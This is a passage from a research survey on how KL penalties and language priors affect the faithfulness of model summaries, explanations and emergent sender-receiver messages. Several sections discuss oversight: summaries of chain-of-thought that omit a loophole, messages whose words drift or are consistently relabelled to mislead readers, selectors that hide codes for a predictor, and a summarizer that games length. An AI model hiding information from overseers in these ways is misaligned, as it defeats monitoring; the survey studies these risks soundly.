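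$$\tilde p(y_t)\;\propto\; p(y_t\mid \text{document})\left(\frac{p(y_t\mid \text{document})}{p(y_t\mid \text{no document})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For summaries they set α to 0.5, and all eight models they tried improved. On XSum, LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, rose from 47.7 to 66.4 on an automatic factuality measure.

Part of that gain may have nothing to do with the prior. The comparison was with nucleus sampling, the least faithful method in Wan and colleagues' tests. Where the model without the document has no strong preference, the formula raises the probabilities from the model with the document to the power 1.5, which is equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature to two thirds. A fairer comparison would have included ordinary sampling at that temperature.

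Their question-answering tests don't have this problem, because both methods always took the top-scoring word. In one test, the experimenters took a document that answers a question and replaced the true answer with a random name. A faithful model should give the new name. LLaMA-30B did so 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the correction. In another test, the model has to write a version of "Better late than never" that ends in "early". With the correction, its success rate on such proverbs rose from 25.8% to 50.6%.

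In these cases, the source contains a statement that the prior makes very unlikely, and the prior clearly does harm, though how much depends on the model. The larger version of FLAN-T5, which had been trained to follow instructions, gave the name swapped into the document 73.0% of the time without the correction and only 77.1% with it. On the original documents, whose answers agreed with common knowledge, the correction lowered its accuracy from 85.5% to 82.5%.

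### A KL penalty on a summarizer

None of these experiments changed the penalty used in training. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, did. They fine-tuned a model on XSum and then trained it further by reinforcement learning. The reward was the log of the probability, according to a classifier, that the article supports the summary. A KL penalty kept the model near its fine-tuned starting point. The researchers gave the reward a weight of 1 − α and the penalty a weight of α, so the optimal distribution is

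$$q^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;P(\text{supported})^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

The exponent is 9 at the lighter penalty (α = 0.1) and 4 at the heavier one (α = 0.2). For example, the starting model might be equally likely to write two summaries, while the classifier gives one a 100% chance of being supported by the article and the other a 50% chance. At the optimum, the trained model is 512 times as likely to write the first summary as the second under the lighter penalty, and 16 times as likely under the heavier one.

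Human raters judged 100 summaries from each version of the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters.

| Share of "yes" ratings | Fine-tuned only | Heavier penalty | Lighter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article supports everything | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Understandable | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Covers the main point | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |

With a lighter penalty for straying from the reference model, the summaries were much better supported and no less readable. The theory predicts this when the reference model is often wrong and the reward favours being right. The reference model received the article, but it had learned from the journalists' sentences, only 23.6% of which the same raters found fully supported. A heavier penalty therefore kept the summaries closer to a model that had learned to make unsupported claims.

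The 17.6-point gap can't all be credited to the lighter penalty, because the two versions also used different sampling temperatures, 1 for the lighter penalty and 0.3 for the heavier. When Roit and colleagues varied the two settings separately in other runs, a lighter penalty and a higher temperature each raised the classifier's measure of support. The classifier also accepted 94.7% of the lighter-penalty summaries, while people accepted only 56.6%. Many of the errors it missed were names, places and job titles that weren't in the article.

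There is still reason to keep some penalty. Both versions had one to stop the model from forgetting how to summarize. Even with the heavier penalty, a much smaller model of 220 million parameters learned to cheat by writing summaries about half as long as the journalists'.

### When copying looks like faithfulness

A summary can avoid unsupported claims by being shorter or by copying from the article. Chae and colleagues used a random sentence from each article as its "summary". These scored 97.64 on AlignScore, compared with about 60 for real summaries, even though a random sentence is usually a bad summary.

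Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) corrected for this in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They divided the training examples in Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, into four groups by how many of each headline's words came from the article. They then trained a separate BART model on each group, with no attempt to improve faithfulness. Human raters checked the output for 200 articles.

The model trained on the least copied headlines took 50.3% of its words from the article, and raters judged its output faithful 71.8% of the time. The next two models took 60.6% and 73.6% of their words from the article, and their output was judged faithful 79.5% and 86.7% of the time. The model trained on the most copied headlines took 86.9% of its words from the article and was judged faithful 89.2% of the time. These four points form a curve that shows how much faithfulness to expect at a given level of copying.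 A method is a real improvement only if its output is more faithful than the curve predicts for the amount it copies.

The table compares four other systems with that curve, which joins the four points with straight lines. Loss truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts least well. Dependency arc entailment trains only on the words that a checker marks as supported. The selector, Ladhak and colleagues' own method, chooses among the outputs of the four models above, picking the one with the least copying that a classifier labels as faithful.

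| System | Words from the article | Faithful | Expected for that much copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Dependency arc entailment | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation seems to improve faithfulness by almost four points over the standard model, but it also copies more and falls slightly below the curve. Only the selector is above the curve. It is just 0.9 points more faithful than the standard model, but it copies far less.

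The same problem affects any test of whether anchoring makes text less accurate. If a stronger KL penalty makes a model vaguer, the model will make fewer false claims and may look more faithful. The model will also look more faithful if a weaker penalty makes it quote its source more often. A fair comparison has to hold constant, or at least report, how much information the text contains.

By this standard, Roit and colleagues' result holds up fairly well. The lighter penalty shortened summaries from about 20 words to about 18 and raised the share of words taken from the article from 72% to 75%. But the average length of copied passages hardly changed, and raters found that the summaries covered the main point more often. Wan and colleagues made a similar check on their improved search. Compared with ordinary beam search, it raised faithfulness by 30% in relative terms, while a measure of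 how much the summary reworded the article fell by 7%.

### Rates in more recent models

Later models do much better, although nobody can compare the rates directly with those from 2020. Vectara has run a public ranking of hallucination rates since 2023. It later added FaithJudge, in which a language model looks for hallucinations with the help of examples that people have already marked. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives these rates for models of that time:

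| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.7% |

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that FaithJudge's rates cover answers to questions and descriptions of structured data as well as summaries. All of these models now have stronger successors, and Vectara has since built a harder set of articles to distinguish between models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4. The differences between models are not evidence about anchoring, because the models differ in size, data and nearly every part of their training.

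### Summaries of a model's own reasoning

Some developers show users a summary of a model's chain of thought instead of the chain itself. The same tests apply, with the reasoning text as the source, but an overseer also needs to know whether the summary leaves out anything important, which a hallucination rate doesn't measure. If one sentence in a 100-sentence chain of thought mentions a loophole, a summary of the other 99 can be free of hallucination and still omit the sentence the overseer needs to see.

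Training against hallucination could even encourage this. Roit and colleagues looked at 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. Dropping details is often a sensible way to avoid mistakes in a news summary, but someone may be reading a summary of reasoning to find the unusual details.

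The language prior adds a separate risk, because a summarizer that is unsure about an odd passage in programming work might describe it as an ordinary honest attempt. Tests of context-aware decoding showed this kind of error with replaced names and altered proverbs, but didn't involve reasoning text. A direct test would insert misconduct into a chain of thought, have a model summarize the chain, and check how often someone who reads only the summary can tell that the misconduct took place.

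## Rationale studies: explanations trained to sound like human ones

Researchers trained early rationale generators on reasons that people had written, because they had no record of a model's real reasons.

### Learning from human reasons

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected more than half a million such reasons for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the important words and wrote a reason. One pair, labelled a contradiction, was "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The worker's reason was that holding a stick means using one's hands.

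The first model Camburu and colleagues built read both sentences, chose a label and then wrote a reason for it. Training minimised

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{label}}-(1-\alpha)\sum_t \log p(w_t\mid w_{<t},\,x,\,\text{label})$$

where x is the sentence pair. The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises the model for giving low probability to the words $w_t$ that the worker wrote. This is the same kind of loss as in a warm start, and it has the gap Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, since no part of it depends on how the model chose its own label.

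Models can choose labels by shortcuts. A network that reads only the second sentence gets 67% of SNLI labels right, partly because words like "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. Suppose the first sentence describes a man eating, the second says he is sleeping, and a model answers "contradiction" purely because of the word "sleeping". A person would explain that nobody can eat and sleep at the same time. Training on human explanations makes the model more likely to write this too, even though it isn't how the model chose its answer.

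Camburu and colleagues found that shortcuts are much less useful for writing explanations than for choosing labels. A network trained to explain from the second sentence alone scored 6.83 out of 100 for correct explanations, while a similar network chose the right label for 66 of the same 100 examples. But the full model's explanations could still be unfaithful, because the part that writes them has access to both sentences, while the part that chooses the label can still rely on one word.

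The full model's labels were 83.96% accurate, about the same as without explanations. Where the label was right, only 34.68% of the explanations were correct. In a second design, the model wrote the explanation first, and a separate network then chose the label from the explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to 81.71% and correct explanations rose to 64.27%, though part of that rise came from a better architecture. "Correct" here means a good argument for the label, so neither explanation score measures faithfulness to the model's process. In the second design, however, the label can depend only on what the explanation contains.

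### Naming features that aren't in the picture

The influence of a language prior is easier to see when a model explains a picture, because anyone can look at the picture. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a model to justify identifications of birds, using 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The model received a photograph and the predicted species, and wrote a sentence about the bird's features. In simplified form, training minimised

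$$-\log p(\text{human sentence}\mid\text{photo, species})\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(\text{species}\mid\text{model's sentence})\big]$$

The first term, the relevance loss, rewards the model for imitating people's descriptions. The second, the discriminative loss, rewards sentences that let a classifier guess the species without seeing the photograph. The model can therefore be rewarded for mentioning a feature typical of the species even if the bird in the photograph lacks it.

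One baseline, which received only the species name, mentioned a red spot on the head for every downy woodpecker. This was true of one photograph and false of another. The full model mentioned the spot only where it was visible, so in this case having the photograph corrected the assumption based on the species name. But the name still strongly influenced the full model. When the researchers labelled photographs of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole as "painted bunting", a very colourful species, the model mentioned colours that weren't there.

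Comparing the text with human descriptions is a poor way to catch such errors. CIDEr measures how much a text overlaps with what people wrote about the same photograph. A baseline that received only the species name scored 43.8 on this measure, slightly higher than the 42.0 scored by a baseline that received only the photograph.

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, attributed false features to "a strong class prior" and added a check:

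1. The earlier model writes 100 candidate sentences, and the system discards any with a log-probability below −5.
2. The system splits each remaining sentence into phrases such as "red beak" and uses another model to find the best-matching region of the photograph for each.
3. A critic scores how well the regions support the whole sentence, and the system keeps the sentence with the highest score.

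The researchers altered human descriptions, for example by changing "red head" to "black head", and trained the critic to score the originals higher.

Raters then checked sentences for 2,000 photographs. All the phrases in a sentence were right 52.10% of the time when the system took the most probable candidate, and 61.97% of the time when it used the critic. (The paper's text gives 51.49% and 59.67% instead.) Both methods chose from the same 100 candidates, so choosing by likelihood missed more accurate sentences that were available. Some anchoring to probable wording was still useful, because without the probability threshold the critic could give high scores to clumsy sentences that mention a bird's long neck twice.

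All of this concerns faithfulness to the photograph. Hendricks and colleagues state in their 2016 paper that they aim to justify an identification, not to describe the classifier's internal steps. A true sentence about a red eye doesn't show that the classifier used the eye.

### Searching for contradictions

One indirect test of faithfulness to the process behind an answer is to check whether a model contradicts itself. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, tested the *e-SNLI* model that explains before it chooses a label. They constructed contradictions of each explanation by deleting "not" or by moving its contents into a template for a different label. A second model, trained to work backwards from explanations, proposed a new second sentence that might lead the original model to give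 the contradictory explanation. The researchers then gave the original model the new sentence pair and checked whether it wrote exactly that explanation.

In one case the first sentence was about a man snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the model answered "entailment" and explained that snowboarding is done outside. When it was "The guy is outside", the model answered "contradiction" and explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

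Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 contradictions, of which 540 were distinct. In a sample of 100, the researchers judged 82% of the new inputs realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.51% of the test set. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand had failed.

A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful. As Camburu and colleagues point out, a model might detect a dog in an image when answering one question and miss it when answering another, and report both results faithfully. The snowboarding case may be similar, because that model's label came only from its explanation, so the false statement about snowboarding did lead to the wrong answer.

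### Predicting the model from its explanation

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will answer. Researchers call this simulatability. The simplest version of the test has an obvious loophole, because an explanation that merely repeats the answer will pass it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, corrected for this. They trained an observer, itself a language model, to predict another model's answers. They then divided explanations into "leaking" ones, from which the observer could get the answer without seeing the question, and the rest. The score is

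$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}}+\Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

where Δ is the observer's accuracy with the question and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the question alone.

For example, suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 95%. The other 20 lower its accuracy from 60% to 45%. The ordinary average is a gain of 17 points, but LAS is (25 − 15)/2, or 5 points.

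Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those from four systems, all small by current standards. The table gives results on commonsense questions. BLEU measures how many phrases an explanation shares with a human one.

| Source of explanations | Observer's accuracy | LAS | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.11% | 14.73 | – |
| Separate models, an explanation for each possible answer | 88.53% | 10.32 | 7.14 |
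| Separate models, one explanation before the answer | 82.21% | 3.76 | 7.12 |
| One model, explanation based on its answer | 92.31% | −1.31 | 5.43 |
| One model, explanation not based on its answer | 81.05% | −7.07 | 6.33 |

The fourth row shows why the adjustment matters, because its explanations led to the highest observer accuracy before the adjustment but were no help after it. Similarity to human text was also a poor guide to LAS. On SNLI, the two systems that used one model for both jobs had nearly equal BLEU scores (19.41 and 19.54) but LAS scores of 4.34 and −15.83.

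The same study measured plausibility by asking crowd workers to rate the same explanations from 1 to 5. Among leaking explanations for commonsense questions, those that helped the observer averaged 2.58 and those that misled it averaged 2.39, a gap well within the margin of error. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. People's ratings were therefore almost useless for finding the explanations that gave the observer new information about the model.

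Hase and colleagues also added a reward to the imitation loss for explanations that helped the observer, with a penalty for leaking the answer. With the more stable of two training methods, BLEU fell in all four cases and LAS rose in three, but only one of the increases was statistically significant. In that case, LAS rose from −15.83 to −10.08 while BLEU fell from 19.54 to 16.74. This is weak evidence that moving away from human phrasing can make explanations more informative about the model.

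Training on a reward from a model observer risks favouring explanations that only another model can use. When three of the researchers acted as the observer on 600 examples, they found that people were better at predicting people and models were better at predicting models. High simulatability also doesn't prove faithfulness, for the same reason that better decisions didn't in Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighting example.

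### Whether labels and rationales fail together

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) argue that if a rationale has anything to do with a model's answer, the two should at least depend on the same input. They cite a warning from the developers of one rationale-generating system that it could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

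The first test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. In one example, the question was what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. With little noise, the model answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason. When the variance of the noise reached 20, the answer and the explanation failed together, and the explanation became "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across three datasets, labels and rationales broke down at similar noise levels.

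In the second test, the researchers hid the words that most affected the label and retrained the model. This worsened the rationales more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most for the rationale also lowered label accuracy.

The models passed both tests, but Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these as necessary but not sufficient conditions. Noise that makes a question unreadable would probably ruin the label and the rationale even if the model computed them separately. In the earlier example of the sleeping man, hiding the word "sleeping" would damage both the shortcut and the invented reason. The tests can catch a rationale with no connection to the answer, but not one that mentions the words the model relied on and misstates how it used them.

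### Selecting words instead of writing them

Another approach gives up free text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a system in which one network selects words from the input and a second makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers call such selections extractive rationales. Training minimised the prediction error plus

$$\lambda_1\,(\text{words selected})+\lambda_2\,(\text{switches between selected and unselected words})$$

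The first part keeps the rationale short. The second favours whole phrases over scattered words, which is a mild constraint for readability. The researchers provided no human rationales.

In a beer review, the system might predict a high rating for appearance from the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Between 80% and 96% of the selected words came from sentences about the aspect being rated. The selected words don't form fluent prose, but they come with a guarantee that a written rationale lacks: no unselected word can directly influence the second network's prediction.

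However, extractive rationales can't include reasoning that isn't in the input. In the hamburger question, the input doesn't include the premise that eating with friends is usually enjoyable. A free-text rationale can add it, which is why Wiegreffe and colleagues considered free text necessary for commonsense tasks.

Selected words can also mislead, because the first network, the selector, can work out the answer by itself and signal it to the second in code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The second network could then predict perfectly from a rationale that explains nothing. In a real beer review, one version of the system selected ". looks", "no" and "no". The proposed fix adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and trains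 the selector to make it fail. The system then selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) finds that such codes can arise even in clean data, for example when a full stop comes to mean "positive".

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested for hidden signals by training a classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For Lei and colleagues' method on film reviews, the classifier correctly predicted the system's decision 69.11% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The second network could therefore have used the positions, though this doesn't prove that it did.

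Their other example, a hypothetical one, shows how imitation can bring the original problem back. A film review reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and decides on that basis. If it has also learned to imitate human rationales, it will pass "disappointed" to the second network, because people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The second network then predicts "negative" from an acceptable word, so the preference for human-like reasons hides the real cause from an overseer who would want to know it.

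Jacovi and Goldberg propose predicting from the full text first, then selecting words and checking that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. This shows that the words support the answer, but not that they were the model's only reason.

### Explanations from current models

The models in these experiments learned to explain from datasets like *e-SNLI*. Current models can explain their answers on request, and the evidence about them is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a model's behaviour with and without its self-explanations. The explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among proprietary models.

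So fluent explanations can contain information about how a model behaves. But even in the best cases, about two thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong. An explanation can also improve predictions on average while leaving out an important cause in a particular case.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such results. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models produce self-explanations by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how they reached the answer. It also argues that older tests are poorly suited to these models, because the same input can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. A contradiction of the kind Camburu and colleagues looked for might therefore come from random sampling. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that tests differ in their assumptions,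 and that their conclusions vary between tasks and models.

One remedy is to keep training by imitation but change the examples. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used an attribution method, which estimates how much each input word affected the model's answer, to construct one-word explanations. Training on these generally made self-explanations more faithful, with some evidence of improvement on longer explanations and new classification tasks. The tasks were simple, and the training explanations are only as accurate as the attribution method. Still, the result suggests that learning from examples need not harm faithfulness if the examples describe what influenced the model instead of what would persuade a person.

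### How readers respond when the answer is wrong

An unfaithful explanation does more damage if it makes readers accept wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that language models' explanations made people rely more on the models' answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) and *PaperTrail* (2026) both summarise these findings.

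In an invented example, a model is right 80 times out of 100, and readers accept 70% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Adding explanations raises this to 85% for right and wrong answers alike. Readers now accept 68 right answers instead of 56, and 17 wrong ones instead of 14. One in five accepted answers is wrong with or without explanations, so the explanations made readers more trusting but no better at spotting errors.

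Explanations can help people do a task. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether one party should trust another. With explanations from a language model, their accuracy rose by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. But an average gain can hide harm on the questions where the explanation is wrong, and those questions matter most for oversight.

These comparisons are between an explanation and no explanation, so they don't isolate the effect of fluency. A direct test would pair the same wrong answer with fluent and awkward explanations that have the same content. Kim and colleagues did find that people relied less on wrong answers when they could check sources or when the model's text was visibly inconsistent. If anchoring removes inconsistencies without correcting the errors behind them, readers will lose one of the few warnings they use.

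## Models that pass messages in words, with and without a language-model penalty

The rationale generators learned what to say and how to say it from the same human examples, but another group of experiments separates the two. A sender model writes a short text about some input, and a receiver model uses the text to rebuild the input or complete a task. Training rewards success, which doesn't require ordinary English, so researchers often add a language-model penalty to keep the text readable. They can also train the same system without the penalty, which tests fairly directly how anchoring a text to ordinary language affects its content.

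### Shortening a sentence and rebuilding it

Miao and Blunsom trained a sender to shorten news sentences and a receiver to rebuild the originals. For a sentence s and a compression c, training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim q(c|s)}[\log p(s|c)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c|s)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

The first term rewards compressions that let the receiver recover the sentence. The second is a KL penalty toward a pretrained language model, p(c), that isn't given the sentence, so the limit on information described earlier applies.

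This language model favoured short texts. With the penalty at full weight, the sender would tend to write very short compressions, and the receiver would gradually stop relying on them, much as in posterior collapse. Miao and Blunsom kept the penalty weight, λ, at 0.1 in every experiment, so their results can't show how the prior affected accuracy. Their sender could only copy words from the original sentence, which left little room for a private vocabulary.

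Baziotis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *SEQ³*, removed that restriction and tested the system without its prior. SEQ³ works as follows:

1. The sender reads a news sentence and receives a target length, which is a random fraction of the original length.
2. It writes a shorter sentence one word at a time, choosing from its whole vocabulary.
3. The receiver tries to rebuild the original from those words.
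4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the sum of four losses.

The reconstruction loss is the negative log-probability that the receiver assigns to the original words. The language-prior loss is the KL divergence between the sender's next-word probabilities and those of a language model trained on news sentences. A topic loss compares the average word vectors of the summary and the original, with rarer words weighted more heavily. A length loss trains the sender to stop on time.

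SEQ³ passes real words from the sender to the receiver. Passing a blend of many words' vectors would make training easier, but a blend can carry far more information than a word, so SEQ³ uses the blend only to calculate how to adjust the sender.

The table compares the results with newspaper headlines. ROUGE-1 measures shared words and ROUGE-2 measures shared pairs of adjacent words.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
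|---|---|---|
| Full SEQ³ | 25.39 | 8.21 |
| Without the language prior | 24.48 | 6.68 |
| Without the topic loss | 3.89 | 0.10 |
| First eight words of the sentence | 21.86 | 7.66 |

Removing the prior lowered ROUGE-1 by about 4% and ROUGE-2 by about 19%. The sender still used mostly the same kinds of words but put them in a worse order. Without the topic loss, training failed altogether. Baziotis and colleagues conclude that the topic loss drives what the summary includes and the prior drives how it is worded. So the prior did not harm quality as they measured it.

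However, a false summary can share many words with a headline. Fevry and Phang (2018), in *Unsupervised Sentence Compression using Denoising Auto-Encoders*, give an example from their own system. In the original sentence, stocks rose after a weak report on economic growth and upbeat company earnings. In the summary, investors reacted to "upbeat economic news", which reuses words from the original but applies "upbeat" to the economic news instead of the earnings.

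Human ratings also suggest that ROUGE misses a lot. In *BottleSum*, West, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built two summarizers whose ROUGE-1 scores on one standard dataset were 22.85 and 22.30, close to SEQ³'s 22.13. But when crowd workers compared summaries of 100 CNN sentences, they preferred SEQ³'s summary in only 5% of comparisons with one system and 9% with the other, and rated it much lower for agreement with the source. The ROUGE scores and the ratings came from different datasets, so this isn't a strict test of ROUGE. Still, a change of one or two ROUGE points is weak evidence about accuracy, and Baziotis and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether the prior made SEQ³'s summaries more or less accurate.

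West and colleagues also object to the reconstruction reward itself, because it favours minor details. If a sentence mentions that Hong Kong has over seven million people, keeping the number helps the receiver reconstruct the text even when the article is about something else. This is a fault in a news summary, but it could help an overseer looking for unusual details, which training against hallucination tends to remove.

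### Why a prior can't fix what words mean

Language drift is when models gradually stop using words in their ordinary way as they train on a task. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) studied a sender and a receiver that started with no language. The sender saw a photograph and wrote a message, and the receiver had to pick that photograph out of 128. One version used a KL penalty to push the sender's messages toward a language model trained on human captions.

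The receiver chose correctly 95.65% of the time without the penalty and 52.51% with it. A receiver that learned from real human captions also scored 52.51%. The penalty greatly reduced task performance but left the messages about as useful as human captions. Much of the loss is probably because an unconditional prior limits how much information a message can carry.

The language-model penalty did not guarantee that the messages meant what they appeared to mean. Havrylov and Titov call it a weak form of grounding (tying words to the things they describe). They point out that the word "red" in the models' language might not refer to the color red.

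For example, suppose a sender has to report whether a shirt is red or blue, and the language model gives each word a probability of 0.5. A sender that always names the right colour and one that always names the wrong colour both have a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the language model. A receiver that has learned the swap still picks the right shirt every time, so neither the reward nor the penalty favours the truthful sender.

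*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a general version of this for text descriptions of activations. If the sender relabels its messages consistently and the receiver undoes the relabelling, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who reads the words in their ordinary sense will believe false claims.

If the reference model sees the shirt, the two senders have different divergences from it. When it names the right colour with probability 0.9, the truthful sender's divergence is 0.11 nats and the swapped sender's is 2.30. A KL penalty can therefore help words keep their usual meanings, but only if the reference model has access to what is being described and usually describes it correctly.

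### Translation through English

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured the drift in meaning. The sender translated French into English, and the receiver translated that English into German. Both models had learned to translate by training on TED talks. The researchers then trained them together on image captions, rewarding the sender when the receiver gave high probability to the correct German. They used human English translations only to check the messages afterwards.

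Some versions added the message's log-probability under an English language model to the reward. The researchers also gave a bonus for varied word choice, so the two terms together worked much like a KL penalty. Other versions used a model trained to match human captions with images, and added its score for how well the message matched the captioned photograph. The BLEU scores compare each translation with a human one.

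| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward, language model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The language model in the last two rows was trained on Wikipedia. With a language model trained on image captions instead, English BLEU reached 25.05 without the images and 26.24 with them.

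Training on the task reward alone more than halved the quality of the English while the German improved. Given a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and repeated "table" several times, yet the receiver still produced the German word for "man". In this experiment, adding the language-model penalty recovered most of the lost English quality and also improved the German.

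But it didn't restore all kinds of words equally. Lee and colleagues counted how often the sender used a word that appeared in the human translation, this time on sentences from TED talks.

| Kind of word | Task reward only | With language model | With language model and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
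| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

The language model restored grammatical words but barely helped with nouns and verbs. Adjectives became rarer, which looks like a real drawback of anchoring. In the jacket example, the sender with the language model wrote a nearly grammatical sentence but left out "black", and so did the German. Adding the images brought the colour back. This test counts a correct synonym as a miss, so the absolute percentages are too low, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

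Messages from the version with only the language model were also slightly more probable as English than those from the version with images, but they were further from the correct translation. Adding images still helped when the language model was better. With a language model trained on Wikipedia and two sets of captions together, images raised English BLEU from 23.60 to 24.75.

Some words acquired new meanings. One model, which Lee and colleagues don't identify, used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions whose human translation contained "child". They saw such swaps mainly with the task reward alone, less often when the language model was added, and never when both the language model and the images were added. The language model alone seems to have reduced this kind of drift without eliminating it.

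### Fluent, true and still misleading

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested whether people could understand the messages. The sender described one of two similar cartoon scenes, and the receiver had to pick the right one. The sender started as a captioning model trained on human descriptions, and the KL penalty kept it close to that model. Unlike Havrylov and Titov's language model, the captioning model took the target picture as input.

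| Sender | Trained receiver succeeds | People succeed | Words shared with human captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original captioner | 77% | 78% | 73% |
| Task training, no penalty | 82% | 62% | 33% |
| Task training, with penalty | 79% | 69% | 70% |

People would succeed half the time by guessing. Without the penalty, the sender wrote strings such as "it is camping camping". The penalty recovered nearly all of the lost overlap with human captions but less than half of the lost human understanding. One penalised message, "mike is sitting on the tent", was good English, but the researchers said "on" was wrong for that picture. People judged the original captioner in a separate session, so the comparison with it is only rough. The gap between the penalised and unpenalised senders is about twice its standard error, given 400 judgements of each.

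Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency, and semantic drift is a mismatch between a message's literal meaning and the picture. Pragmatic drift happens when the receiver interprets a message differently from how a person would.

One experiment isolated pragmatic drift by letting the sender choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training adjusted only how the sender chose, the receiver picked the right picture 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training also adjusted how both models processed images, the receiver's success rose to 96% while people's fell to 88%. One message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both pictures, yet the receiver picked the right one. The two models may have come to use the sentence to mean a yellow hat,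 or something as obscure as the picture's brightness.

A penalty on wording can't prevent this, because the sentence is already ordinary English, and checking the message against the picture wouldn't reveal it. Researchers can detect the problem only by comparing what the trained receiver gets from the text with what a person gets from it.

Some remedies worked better than the penalty alone. When Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the adapting receiver with a fixed one that had learned from human captions, people's success with the penalised sender rose from 69% to 75%. In another version, they froze the captioner and trained only the choice among 20 captions drawn from it. People then succeeded 86% of the time, better than with the original captioner. Havrylov and Titov trained the sender on human captions alongside the game, and its captions were about as close to human ones as those of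 a sender trained only on captioning.

Other researchers return to human language during training. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) starts with a model trained on human data, then alternates between imitation and task training. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that this method lowers the probability the model assigns to real human text, while training on human text and the task simultaneously can collapse in the late stages. They combine the two methods to reduce both problems.

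### Small models and simple tasks

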